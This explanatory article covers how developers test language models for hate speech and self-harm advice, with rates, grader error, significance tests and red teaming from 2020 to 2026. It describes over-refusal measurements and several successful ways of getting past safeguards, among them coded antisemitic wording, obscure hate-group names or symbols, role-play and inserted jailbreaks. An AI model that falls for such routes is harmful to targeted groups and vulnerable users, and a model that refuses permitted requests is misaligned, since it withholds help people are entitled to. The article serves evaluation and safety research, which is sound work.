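# Measuring hate speech and self-harm advice in language models: internal quantitative tests and qualitative red teaming

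## Two ways to test a model for hate speech and self-harm advice

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer almost any message. Some people ask them for abuse aimed at an ethnic or religious group, and others write while thinking about hurting themselves. Developers set policies for acceptable answers in both situations and test new models against those policies. They report the results in a system card, a document published with the model that describes its safety tests and safeguards.

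In an internal quantitative evaluation, a developer runs a repeatable set of prompts through the model, and a grader (a classifier, another language model or a person) decides whether each answer breaks the policy. The result is a rate for one category of content, such as 98% acceptable answers to hateful requests. In red teaming, people, or models acting for them, probe the model for harmful behavior without a fixed script and adapt to what they see. They produce transcripts and descriptions.

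Developers use both quantitative tests and qualitative red teaming. They can use the rate of failures in a test to compare this year's model with last year's, while a red-teaming transcript can show a failure that nobody had thought to count. It is less clear which kinds of failure a rate reveals and which ones people find only by probing the model and reading its responses. Eight cases from 2023 to 2026 bear on that question, starting with GPT-4, which OpenAI put through both internal tests and expert red teaming.

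### What the policies cover

OpenAI publishes its category definitions with a moderation classifier, a free model that other developers use to flag harmful text and images. *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) defines hate as content that expresses, incites or promotes hate on the basis of race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability status or caste. Abuse of groups outside this list, such as chess players in OpenAI's example, counts as harassment instead. A narrower category, hate/threatening, covers hateful content that also includes violence or serious harm toward the targeted group.

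The definition uses the word "hate" to define hate, so whoever grades an answer still has to decide where criticism, satire or quotation crosses the line. (The antisemitic posts of the chatbot Grok in July 2025 are the case where that difficulty matters most.)

OpenAI has one general category for self-harm and two narrower ones. The general category covers content that promotes, encourages or depicts acts such as suicide, cutting and eating disorders. Self-harm/intent covers speakers who express that they are harming themselves or intend to, and self-harm/instructions covers encouragement to self-harm or advice on how to do it. The two narrower categories roughly match the two sides of a chat, since users typically express intent and models must not supply instructions. A test of instructions can check whether the model withheld them, but a test of intent has to judge how the model treated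 the person.

Companies also define self-harm differently. OpenAI includes eating disorders, whereas Anthropic, the developer of Claude, scores disordered eating separately, so the two companies' "self-harm" rates do not cover the same content.

An answer to someone in distress can fail by giving details that make self-harm easier or by agreeing that self-harm brings relief. It can also fail by refusing coldly, which leaves the person without help, still isolated and unheard, and perhaps less inclined to ask again. Under Anthropic's published protocol, Claude should respond with empathy and support, point the person toward trained helpers and people they trust, and produce nothing that promotes or facilitates self-harm. The company reasons that reducing isolation and making people feel heard help to stabilize a crisis.

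Researchers outside the companies have tried to describe these failures in more detail. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) sorts replies to suicidal thoughts into five groups: nonresponsive, explicit refusal, deferral, generic non-engagement, and engaged. A reply with a helpline number counts as deferral only if the number replaces a real answer, and as engaged if the reply also responds to what the person said. A language model then checks every reply against 29 yes-or-no items, which include signs of inattention, stigma, wrong information and uncritical affirmation, so even a warm, engaged reply can be flagged for several problems.

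*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) reports how often each behavior occurred instead of grading replies as right or wrong, on the grounds that no single reply is correct when a person turns down a referral. The study ran 150 conversations with each chatbot (three levels of severity, five opening messages per level, and ten repetitions of each message). The behaviors included dropping the referral after the user said no and offering the chatbot itself as the user's support in place of other help. This is a sensible way to study the problem, but it does not produce the single pass rate that a developer wants when comparing models.

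### From a policy to a rate

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model the company released in September 2026, provides an example of a quantitative evaluation. The card covers 16 policy areas drawn from Anthropic's rules on acceptable use.

Once the developer has a policy, it needs test prompts. Anthropic's basic test is single-turn (one message and one answer) and runs in seven languages, including Arabic and Russian. For suicide and self-harm, Anthropic has described writing artificial prompts in three groups: clearly concerning requests, benign ones (about suicide prevention research, for example), and ambiguous ones, where fiction, research or an indirect expression of distress leaves the user's intent unclear.

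OpenAI instead builds its main test from real usage. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses prompts from cases that OpenAI's existing models had handled badly. The company chose hard cases because its older test was saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them. The failure rate on such a set is a poor guide to how often ordinary users encounter failures, and OpenAI warns readers not to use it that way.

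Tests that use single messages miss a good deal, because people often reveal what they want gradually. Both companies therefore also run multi-turn tests, which cover a whole conversation. At Anthropic, policy experts write a persona, an aim and a set of tactics, and a second Claude model simulates that user. OpenAI has a set of self-harm conversations in which the user's intent is typically not clear from any single message but can be clear from the whole conversation.

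Next the developer chooses which version of the product to test and collects the model's answers. Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 once on its own and once with the system prompt of its consumer chat site, the standing instructions that a product gives the model before the user's first message. The model gave harmless answers to 94.67% of harmful single-turn requests on its own and to 99.53% with the system prompt. That is about 53 failures per thousand requests without the system prompt and 5 with it. Because the configuration can change the failure count tenfold, a reported rate is incomplete without it.

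The grader then reads every answer. When there are thousands of answers, the grader is usually another language model, and its strictness directly affects the score. Anthropic deliberately grades conservatively. Many of the answers about illegal drugs that it counted against Fable 5.1 discouraged drug use, but failed because they also included procedural detail. A more lenient grader would have given the same answers a higher score.

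Graders also make mistakes, which matter most when failures are rare. Suppose a model gives 10 bad answers in 1,000, and the grader catches all of them but wrongly flags 2% of the good ones. The grader will report about 30 failures, and about 20 of them will be false alarms.

OpenAI's figures for its moderation classifier give some idea of the difficulty, although the company's newer tests use language models as graders. The classifier's scores come from the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure that approaches 1 when a classifier catches nearly all the bad content and flags little that is harmless. On public test data at its release in 2024, it scored 0.950 for sexual content but 0.790 for hate, 0.711 for threatening hate and 0.673 for self-harm instructions. (The measure also depends on how common each category is in the data, so part of that spread may have nothing to do with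 difficulty.)

A classifier can also learn to treat the name of a group as a sign of hate. To teach the classifier the difference, OpenAI used template sentences that make the same unkind remark about a demographic group and about a household object. For an earlier version of the classifier, 69,000 such artificial examples raised the average score on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551.

Finally, the developer divides the number of acceptable answers by the number of prompts to get the safe response rate. OpenAI calls this rate not_unsafe in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) and safe completion rate in its 2026 cards. Anthropic calls it the harmless response rate.

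### The paired test for over-refusal

A model that refused every request would score 100% on all of these tests, so developers also run a matching set of acceptable prompts on sensitive subjects and count how many the model refuses. These unnecessary refusals are called over-refusals. Anthropic's benign set covers the same 16 areas and seven languages as its harmful one. Fable 5.1 refused none of the benign prompts without the system prompt and 0.34% with it, so the instructions that removed most of the harmful answers also caused a small number of over-refusals. OpenAI plots over-refusal against performance on harmful prompts, and reported that GPT-6 Astra improved on both relative to its predecessors.

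The pairing also reflects a change in how OpenAI trains models. The company used to train a model either to help fully or to refuse outright, depending on the request, which worked poorly when the user's intent was unclear. With GPT-5, it moved to what it calls safe completions. It now trains the model to give the most helpful answer that the policy allows, and assesses the safety of the answer rather than the request.

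The two rates together still miss some poor responses to distressed users. Anthropic defines a harmless response to a harmful request as one that did not facilitate the requested harm, so a curt refusal to a person in crisis passes. It doesn't count as over-refusal either, because the person's message belongs to the risky set and not the benign one. Multi-turn tests narrow this gap by applying more criteria to each answer. Anthropic's check whether Claude asks clarifying questions and offers resources without being overbearing, but the results then depend heavily on how well the grader judges tone.

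### Margins of error

Any rate from a limited number of prompts is an estimate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, argued that developers should report how precise it is, which at the time few did for ordinary question-and-answer tests. For a rate p measured on n prompts, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n)

The term p(1−p) is the variance of a single pass-or-fail result. Dividing it by n and taking the square root gives the standard error of the average, and 1.96 standard errors on either side of the mean cover 95% of a normal distribution. A score of 95% on 100 prompts has a margin of about 4 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 91% to 99%. On 1,000 prompts, the margin is about 1.4 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many prompts.

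The formula works worst near 0% and 100%, where safety scores tend to fall. It assumes enough data for the average to follow a bell curve, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) showed how it breaks down at these extremes and on small tests. On 100 prompts, any score between about 96% and 100% gives an interval that runs past 100%, and a perfect score gives a margin of zero, which wrongly implies certainty. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which is asymmetric near the ends of the scale. For 95 passes out of 100, it runs from 88.8% to 97.8%, extending further below the score than the standard interval does.

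A simpler rule applies to perfect scores. If a model fails on none of n prompts, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. This is because a model with failure rate f gets through n independent prompts without a failure with probability (1−f)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when f is close to 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons who reported operations without complications to use the rule, and gave it as valid for n above 30. By the same rule, Fable 5.1's underlying model, which refused none of 300 benign prompts in Anthropic's test on elections, could have a true over-refusal rate of up to about 1%.

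Both calculations treat prompts as independent, but they often aren't. One of Anthropic's multi-turn tests generates ten conversations from each of 16 scenarios. Conversations that share a scenario are likely to pass or fail together, so the 160 results provide less information than 160 unrelated conversations would. Bowyer and colleagues found that even the standard correction for such clusters left the intervals unreliable on small test sets. No margin of this kind accounts for errors caused by a biased grader or by a prompt set that leaves out the way real people talk.

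### How red teamers work

Red teaming is useful because the prompt set may have left something out. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI organizes red teaming with people from outside the company.

OpenAI staff first choose the areas to test, usually based on early results or past policy problems, and write a guiding question for each. For violence and self-harm, the question is whether the model refuses to give answers that support violence or enable self-harm. Staff then recruit red teamers, who may be specialists in a field such as medicine, academic groups, or professional red-teaming firms. They also consider age, gender, location and languages. Location and languages matter a great deal for hate speech, since someone who knows a region's politics will recognize a coded insult that an outsider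 would miss.

The company also decides which version of the model the testers get. Testing an early version without safeguards shows what the model is capable of, but not how the public version will behave. Testing the released product shows how it behaves for the public, but only after users already have it. Instructions range from open-ended, where testers explore as they like, to structured, where they test specified areas and threats. Testers record the prompt and the answer (or the whole conversation), the category of the problem, and a risk level such as low, medium or high. They also note why they chose that level, which preserves context that a pass-or-fail grade would leave out.

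The developer's staff then sort the findings. If an existing policy covers an example, they decide whether the model's answer violated it. If no policy does, they have to consider writing a new one or changing the behavior they want from the model. Red teaming can therefore change what counts as a failure, while a fixed test uses a definition set in advance.

Red-team findings also become new quantitative tests. Red teamers working on DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator, found gaps that included self-harm imagery. OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts like theirs, then used a GPT-4 classifier to check that the system refused the requests or rewrote them safely. According to *AI Red Teaming* (2023), a collection of case studies from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, Microsoft similarly used examples from its weekly red-teaming sprints to build its measurements at scale. The sprints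 did not replace those measurements.

Red teaming is slow and expensive, and its findings become outdated as the model changes. Ahmad and colleagues warn that reading and writing harmful material can harm testers, and they are particularly concerned about testers from marginalized groups. Red teaming also doesn't produce a usable failure rate, because testers look where they expect trouble and keep going when they find it. Ten failures from a week of probing may reflect a common problem or a very rare one.

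Some developers also have people read the transcripts of the quantitative tests. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported an overall harmless response rate almost two percentage points below that of its previous release, Claude Opus 5. The rate alone does not explain the drop, but the transcripts showed that the model tended to refuse the explicit request and then give closely related practical details while trying to reduce harm. In longer conversations, reviewers saw that it sometimes loosened a limit it had set earlier, which tests of single messages could not have caught.

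## GPT-4 in 2023: internal tests alongside expert red teaming

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a system card that covered both internal quantitative tests and qualitative red teaming of the model. The *GPT-4 System Card* includes hate speech and self-harm advice among the categories OpenAI measured and among the problems red teamers found. Researchers had tried versions of both methods over the previous three years, and the card cites their work.

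### Earlier tests, 2020 to 2022

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built a public test of toxic language from about 100,000 English sentences found on the web. They gave language models the first half of each sentence and let the models write the rest. Perspective API, a commercial classifier, then scored the result for toxicity. Its makers define a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. This definition is much broader than hate speech and does not cover self-harm advice.

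The researchers drew 25 completions for each prompt and counted the prompts that led to at least one toxic completion. For GPT-3, the figure was 87% of the prompts that were already toxic and 50% of the others. These numbers depend heavily on the number of attempts. If every completion has the same chance p of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic completion in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

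A result of 50% over 25 attempts corresponds to a per-attempt probability of about 2.7%, and the same model would score only 13% over five attempts. Stanford AIMS's catalogue entry for the test, *RealToxicityPrompts*, gives results based on five completions per prompt and includes a warning that they are not directly comparable with the original results.

Gehman and colleagues also compared the classifier with their own judgments. Agreement was 88% on 100 documents from the web but 80% on 100 texts written by a language model, the kind of text the test was meant to grade. They cited evidence that such classifiers overestimate toxicity in text that mentions a minority identity or uses African American English.

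OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reported that existing datasets often failed to reflect the misuse the company saw in practice. Some grouped every problem under toxicity, and others used prompts that differed in style from those of real users. The company had also seen kinds of misuse, such as role-play of racist fantasies, that were not prominent in its early risk assessments. It therefore developed its own toxicity measures and its own classifiers for categories including hate speech and self-harm.

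Red teaming was growing over the same period. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic hired 324 crowdworkers in the United States to hold open-ended conversations with a chatbot and try to make it behave badly. At each turn, the worker picked the more harmful of two possible answers, and at the end rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The workers made 38,961 attacks on four types of model in three sizes, and by their own ratings succeeded about 35% of the time.

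Anthropic had earlier found, using RealToxicityPrompts, that a language model became less toxic when first given 14 sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. In this study, however, crowdworkers found a model with this safeguard about as easy to attack as one without it. Ganguli and colleagues suggested that the test's fixed prompts may have been less adversarial than people who adapt to the model's responses. If so, a developer relying on the fixed test alone would have overestimated how well the safeguard worked.

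The human judgments also had problems. Three reviewers read each of 1,000 conversations and rated the attack's success again. Their agreement with one another and with the original attacker was 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker's rating. Coverage was uneven too, with about 50 workers producing some 80% of the attacks. Some of them reused a template for requesting insults, changing only a word or a letter. Hate speech was among the five most common topics in the reviewed sample, while self-harm was one of the less common. Workers chose their own topics, so these frequencies reflect what they wanted to try more than where the models were weak.

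In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) replaced the human attackers with a language model. At DeepMind, they had the model write half a million questions, which they put to a chatbot, and used a classifier to find offensive replies. The classifier flagged 18,444 replies, or 3.7%. When the researchers trained the question-writing model to provoke more offensive replies, the rate passed 40%, but 78% of the questions in that set contained the word "invisible" because the model kept exploiting the same weakness.

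In an older dataset, 36% of the questions from human attackers were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of the questions in the first automated set. Perez and colleagues concluded that human and automated attacks target different failures, and presented their method as a complement to manual testing. They also pointed out that a flawed classifier can miss an entire type of failure, however many questions the attacker writes.

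### What OpenAI measured in GPT-4

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI spent about six months on safety work before releasing it. The GPT-4 card describes internal quantitative evaluations for categories in the company's content policy, such as hate speech, self-harm advice and illicit advice. Each evaluation measured how likely a model was to produce content in a category when given prompts meant to elicit it. Classifiers and human analysts determined whether the generated text contained such content.

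The result is the chance of a bad answer to a prompt written to get one, so it doesn't show how often ordinary users encounter failures. The same is true of the rates from OpenAI's later tests on hard cases. The result also doesn't cover hateful answers to harmless questions.

OpenAI said these tests were meant to automate and speed up the evaluation of checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training, and to make it easier to compare different models on the same safety criteria. A team that changes the training data and wants to know by the next day whether self-harm answers got worse cannot convene experts each time. For both purposes, the test mainly has to stay the same from one run to the next. A grader that misses a fifth of bad answers can still rank two models correctly if it misses the same share for each.

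OpenAI chose to test content areas that it had identified as high risk and was already working to improve. This made the tests useful to the engineers, but it meant the tests covered problems the company already knew about.

### What the experts tried and found

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, and more than 50 took part. They came mainly from fairness, AI alignment, trust and safety (policing abuse on online platforms), disinformation, chemistry, biological risk, cybersecurity, nuclear risk, economics, human-computer interaction, law, education and healthcare. Several of these fields are relevant to hate speech. Healthcare is the closest to self-harm, and OpenAI did not list suicide prevention or crisis counseling.

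OpenAI started with a guess about which areas were riskiest, had the experts test them, and adjusted the plan as results came in. It repeated the process as it added safeguards. The experts tested early versions of the model, including GPT-4-early, which followed instructions but had minimal safety training. They also tested predecessors of GPT-4-launch, the release version. OpenAI staff ran adversarial tests on GPT-4-launch on March 10, 2023, four days before the date OpenAI gave the released model.

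When deliberately probed, GPT-4-early could produce advice or encouragement for self-harm, and harassing, demeaning and hateful content. OpenAI published examples of GPT-4-early and the release version, GPT-4-launch, answering the same prompts. In the self-harm example, GPT-4-early complied with a request for harmful advice, while GPT-4-launch declined, replied that it was sorry the person felt this way, and recommended talking to a mental health professional or a trusted person.

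The hate speech examples were less reassuring. When asked to reword an antisemitic statement so that a social network would not remove it, GPT-4-early suggested coded language. GPT-4-launch did not, but its answer still expressed dislike of people who follow Judaism. OpenAI printed this answer in the column for the safer model, with a general note that GPT-4-launch still had limitations. A grader that checked only whether the model had helped to evade moderation might have passed the answer, even though it is plainly hateful.

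Some other problems OpenAI described would be hard to express as a single rate. A model might refuse to write discriminatory content about one demographic group but agree to write it about another, and an average over all groups would hide the difference. In another example, GPT-4-early wrote demeaning jokes about a disabled Muslim man for a party. GPT-4-launch refused because jokes might offend someone based on religion or disability. OpenAI commented that assuming offensiveness can itself be offensive, but a pass-or-fail test would normally count that refusal as a success.

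OpenAI wrote that the red teaming was "not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks." The participants tended to have advanced degrees or industry experience, and typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries. OpenAI thought this had probably influenced how they interpreted risks and probed the model's values. The quantitative tests had a similar bias, because the company had designed and tested most of its safeguards and measurements in English and from a US point of view. It therefore expected errors, such as labeling text as hateful when people in another culture would not see it that way.

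### The published figures

OpenAI reported three improvements over GPT-3.5, the previous generation of its models. The same figures appear in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

| What OpenAI counted | Prompts | GPT-4 compared with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses to requests for disallowed content | Internal set of unknown size | 82% lower |
| Responses to sensitive requests, such as medical advice and self-harm, that followed policy | Internal set of unknown size | 29% more often |
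| Toxic completions | RealToxicityPrompts, about 100,000 prompts | 0.73%, down from 6.48% |

The first two figures are relative changes, so they do not give the actual failure rates. An 82% drop could take the rate from 50% to 9%, or from 5% to 0.9%. Readers can estimate the rates from OpenAI's bar chart, but OpenAI did not print the exact values. It also did not report the number of prompts, so nobody outside the company can calculate a margin of error.

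The categories are also too broad to answer the obvious questions. The first figure combines all disallowed content, and the second combines self-harm with medical advice. OpenAI had built separate tests for hate speech and self-harm advice, but it published no separate rate for either one. The closest thing to a hate speech result is the toxicity figure, which comes from a public test and covers rude language in general. (It gave no number of completions per prompt. If 0.73% is the chance for a single completion and is the same for every prompt, about 17% of prompts would produce something toxic at least once in 25 attempts.)

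OpenAI credited its safety measures for these improvements. That is plausible, but the figures compare two generations of models, which differed in much more than their safety training. Comparing GPT-4-early with GPT-4-launch on the same prompts would have tested the safety work better. For hate speech and self-harm, OpenAI gave only selected examples of that comparison, without rates.

OpenAI also withheld the prompts, the accuracy of its classifiers, and the share of answers that people had checked. It had a good reason to keep the prompts private, since other developers could train on them and users could copy the ones that drew harmful answers. That reason does not apply to the number of prompts or the classifiers' error rate. OpenAI later disclosed somewhat more. Its 2025 *GPT-4.5 System Card* describes one test that uses 200 real conversations for each moderation category.

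### From expert findings to repeatable tests

OpenAI began with expert red teaming, which helped it decide which automatic tests to build and showed which safeguards were most effective. According to Ahmad and colleagues, the red teamers wrote prompts and judged the answers. The prompts could seed a test set, which a language model could then enlarge, as GPT-4 did for DALL-E 3. The judgments helped OpenAI define the behavior it wanted, and a classifier could then check for that behavior automatically.

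One such classifier for GPT-4 was GPT-4 itself. It received the answer to be classified, sometimes the prompt, and a set of written rules in multiple-choice form. In the simplest version, it classified the answer as a refusal in the desired style, a refusal in an undesired style (an evasive one, for example), disallowed content, or a safe answer that was not a refusal. A longer version had 18 options, including one for answers that mentioned hateful content, self-harm or any of several other subjects only descriptively or neutrally.

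OpenAI used these classifications to train GPT-4, rewarding it for refusing prompts known to be harmful and for not refusing prompts known to be safe. The training prompts came mainly from users who had consented, but the company added others, including some that its red teamers wrote. It also had models rewrite harmful requests into acceptable ones that were as similar as possible, so that GPT-4 would learn not to refuse everything that resembled a harmful request.

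An expert's discovery could therefore affect both the training and the test, which is efficient but makes the score harder to interpret. OpenAI did not say whether it kept the test prompts separate from the training prompts. If the two sets overlapped or were very similar, part of the improvement would reflect practice on those particular requests. The grader poses a related risk. If the same rules determine what the model is rewarded for and what counts as a pass, a mistake in the rules will not show up as a failure.

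OpenAI adapted its existing self-harm prompts to test the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. According to the *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), the company replaced some of the words with pictures, up to two per prompt, to check whether pictures offered an easy way around safeguards built for text.

A year later, OpenAI converted its written safety prompts to audio to test GPT-4o, a model that could speak. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports a safe response rate of 95% for text and 93% for audio. The classifier graded a transcript of each spoken answer, so it could not detect a cold or mocking tone of voice, which would matter to a person in distress.

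The red teaming for GPT-4o was also broader than for GPT-4, with more than 100 people who spoke 45 languages between them. Their findings again led to new quantitative tests. For example, OpenAI noticed during testing that the model occasionally imitated the user's voice without being asked, so it built a classifier to detect this and measured how well it worked. A fixed set of written prompts could not have revealed the problem, because it occurs only in audio.

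### Failures outside the prompt set

A test made from earlier findings can show whether a developer has fixed those problems, but it provides much weaker evidence about anything else. In 2022, Perez and colleagues treated a test in which no question elicits harmful behavior as evidence of low risk only for questions like the ones tested. The 3/n rule for perfect scores has the same restriction.

More red teaming helps, but the results don't show how much remains to be found. Ganguli and colleagues collected nearly 39,000 attacks and knew that their data was still incomplete, because Anthropic staff had informally found successful types of attack that were not in it. One of these used role-play to get hateful and offensive output from the model that Anthropic had trained with human feedback to be harmless.

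When OpenAI released the image version of GPT-4, the model had passed an internal refusal test but still had known failures. For the test, OpenAI turned written requests that the model should refuse into screenshots, and the model met the internal target of refusing 100% of them. Red teamers working with OpenAI found that the model usually refused when a user named a well-known hate group but might comply when the name was obscure or the user supplied only a symbol. It would also sometimes write a song or poem praising a hate figure if the user supplied a picture without naming the person. OpenAI added refusals for some of these cases and acknowledged that others remained.

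## OpenAI's Production Benchmarks: measuring small changes between models

Once a model passes every prompt in a test, as the image version of GPT-4 did on its refusal test, the test can't measure further improvement. OpenAI had a similar problem by August 2025, when it wrote in its GPT-5 card that recent models scored close to perfectly on the Standard evaluation, its main test for disallowed content. Scores stayed high even when OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's safeguards) into requests for abuse, disinformation and hate. The reasoning version of GPT-5 gave acceptable answers 99.9% of the time, compared with 99.5% for its predecessor, o3.

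A saturated benchmark produces too few failures to compare models reliably. Suppose one model fails 0.5% of prompts and its successor fails 1%. On 500 prompts, that means two or three failures against five, a difference that chance could easily produce. To have an 80% chance of detecting this doubling at the usual 5% significance level, a developer would need to give each model about 4,700 prompts. If the prompts were hard enough that the two models failed 10% and 20% of them, about 200 per model would be enough.

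### Hard conversations from real use

The Production Benchmarks, which replace OpenAI's Standard evaluation, first appeared with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks for the user. Both tests cover several languages, but most conversations in the Production Benchmarks have multiple turns. Language models grade the answers, and the score is the not_unsafe rate, the share of answers not graded unsafe. OpenAI reported results from both tests for GPT-5 and said it would soon stop publishing the Standard evaluation.

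OpenAI built the test around real cases that existing models handled badly. This makes the test sensitive, but it can also make new models look safer than they are. If two models each failed 5% of ordinary prompts, but mostly different ones, a test made only from the first model's failures would make the first model look much less safe than the second, even though they are equally safe overall. OpenAI does not name the models whose failures it used, so readers cannot tell which scores this affects.

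OpenAI runs the test on the model without system-level safeguards, the filters and other protections used in the finished product. This prevents a good filter from hiding a decline in the model's own safety. It also means the scores don't show how safe ChatGPT is with those safeguards in place, which is how people use it.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) repeats the warning that error rates on these prompts do not represent ordinary traffic. In *GPT-5.6*, a commentary on a later card, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI adding a chart of results on actual traffic. He cares little whether a determined user can extract hateful statements, as long as such output is rare in practice. That argument is weaker for self-harm, where a rare failure may reach somebody in immediate danger.

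### GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant, a fast model for everyday chat, in May 2026. It compared the model with three earlier Instant models, including its immediate predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant. The table gives OpenAI's results in five of the eight categories and labels each Instant model by its version number. Higher scores mean fewer failures.

| Content | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 5.5 | Change from 5.3 to 5.5, in points |
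|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.923 | 0.852 | 0.904 | 0.827 | −7.7 |
| Self-harm | 0.836 | 0.936 | 0.884 | 0.878 | −0.6 |
| Extremism | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.943 | −5.7 |
| Gore | 0.844 | 0.766 | 0.867 | 0.703 | −16.4 |
| Sexual | 0.932 | 0.940 | 0.857 | 0.806 | −5.1 |

The self-harm score barely moved between the last two models, while the failure rate on hate nearly doubled, from 9.6% to 17.3%. OpenAI described the models as comparable in both categories because neither change was statistically significant. It found statistically significant falls only in the scores for sexual content and for graphic or gratuitous gore. The sexual content score fell by 5.1 points, less than the non-significant 7.7-point fall in the hate score.

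The hate score now includes harassment, which OpenAI previously tested separately. OpenAI merged the two test sets for this card because they overlapped. A fall in the merged score could therefore come from either category.

Merging two test sets into a larger one makes changes easier to detect, but it can hide a change in one part. For GPT-5, OpenAI had reported threatening hate separately and found that the fast version, gpt-5-main, did significantly worse on it than GPT-4o, while the change in non-violent hate was not significant. If threatening hate made up a quarter of a merged set and its score fell by 12 points while the rest stayed the same, the merged score would fall by only 3 points.

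### What the significance test measures

OpenAI used an exact paired McNemar test to decide which changes were significant. The test is paired because both models answer the same prompts. It uses only the prompts that one model passes and the other fails, because prompts with the same result for both models give no information about which is safer.

Suppose the old model passes 90 of 100 prompts and the new one passes 82. The new model fails 14 prompts that the old one passed, and passes 6 that the old one failed. If the models were equally safe, each of these 20 changes would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a fair coin toss. The p-value is the chance of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6, in either direction:

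p = 2 × P(14 or more heads in 20 tosses) = 2 × 60,460 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.12

"Exact" means the calculation uses these coin-toss probabilities directly rather than a bell-curve approximation, which is less reliable for small counts. The fall from 90% to 82% is not significant by the usual 0.05 standard.

If the test is doubled to 200 prompts with the same proportions, 28 prompts worsen and 12 improve. The scores are still 90% and 82%, but p is about 0.017, so the same fall is significant.

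The result also depends on how much the two models' failures overlap. On the original 100 prompts, the score would fall by the same 8 points if 9 prompts worsened and 1 improved, and p would be about 0.02. This is one reason why a 5-point fall can be significant in one category when an 8-point fall in another is not. (A larger set of prompts is another.)

A non-significant fall may therefore be real but too small for the test to confirm. If a new model truly made 14% of prompts worse and 6% better, a test with 100 prompts would detect the change just over a third of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 250 prompts. OpenAI went too far when it attributed GPT-5's non-significant falls, including the one in non-violent hate, to natural noise, because the results are also compatible with a modest loss of safety.

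Testing many categories raises the risk of a false alarm. With eight independent categories and a 5% false-alarm rate in each, the chance of at least one is about 34%. The exact test's false-alarm rate is somewhat below the nominal 5% on small samples, so the real figure would be lower. Still, a single barely significant result among eight is weak evidence unless it appears again on new prompts.

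Comparing each model only with its immediate predecessor can also miss a gradual decline. The self-harm score fell from 0.936 for GPT-5.2 Instant to 0.884 for GPT-5.3 Instant and 0.878 for GPT-5.5 Instant. The last drop is only 0.006, but the total drop is 0.058. A developer could guard against this by also comparing each new model with the best earlier one.

### How small the tests may be

OpenAI did not print the number of prompts beside these scores, but the extremism scores of 1.000, 0.981 and 0.943 match a set of 53 prompts with zero, one and three failures. If that is the size, three prompts worsened between GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant and none could improve, since the older model had a perfect score, which gives p = 0.25. Six prompts would have had to worsen for the drop to be significant, which would have lowered the score to 0.887.

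The hate set was probably also small. A given fall is hardest to confirm when the two models fail entirely different prompts, because that produces the largest number of changes in both directions. Even then, a fall from 0.904 to 0.827 would be significant on anything much above 200 prompts. Since OpenAI found no significant change, the set was probably no larger than that. (Both estimates assume one answer per prompt.)

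Results from three months later make the May fall in hate harder to interpret. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, the company published new scores for the same two Instant models:

| Category | GPT-5.3 Instant, May | GPT-5.3 Instant, August | GPT-5.5 Instant, May | GPT-5.5 Instant, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.904 | 1.000 | 0.827 | 1.000 |
| Self-harm | 0.884 | 0.846 | 0.878 | 0.844 |
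| Gore | 0.867 | 0.812 | 0.703 | 0.604 |

On hate, GPT-5.5 Instant's score rose by 17.3 points between the May and August tables, more than twice the gap between the two models in May. By August, that gap had disappeared. The August score is for the original GPT-5.5 Instant, since OpenAI listed the May and June updates separately. The rise is therefore more likely to come from a change in the test than from a change in the model. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, and that scores from different cards are generally not directly comparable.

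The August hate scores also suggest that the new test is itself becoming saturated. All six models in the table scored 1.000, 0.982 or 0.965, which matches zero, one or two failures on 57 prompts. With so few failures, the test cannot rank these models. By the 3/n rule, even a perfect score on 57 prompts is consistent with a true failure rate as high as about 5% on prompts of this kind.

The self-harm test is more informative. Some of its August scores differ by only 0.002, so the set must have had at least about 330 prompts if every model answered each one once. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.844 originally, 0.875 after its May update and 0.937 after its June update. On a set that large, the June gain would be statistically significant no matter how many prompts both the May and June versions failed. OpenAI's tests could confirm this 6-point improvement on self-harm, although in May they could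 not confirm a larger fall in the hate score.

### When the grader is wrong

McNemar's test deals with chance and takes the grader's verdicts as correct. Suppose that 5% of a model's answers are truly unsafe, and that the grader catches 80% of the unsafe answers but wrongly flags 3% of the acceptable ones. The measured unsafe rate is

0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.03 = 0.0685

or 6.85%, because the false alarms outnumber the missed failures. A developer who knows both error rates can work back to the true figure:

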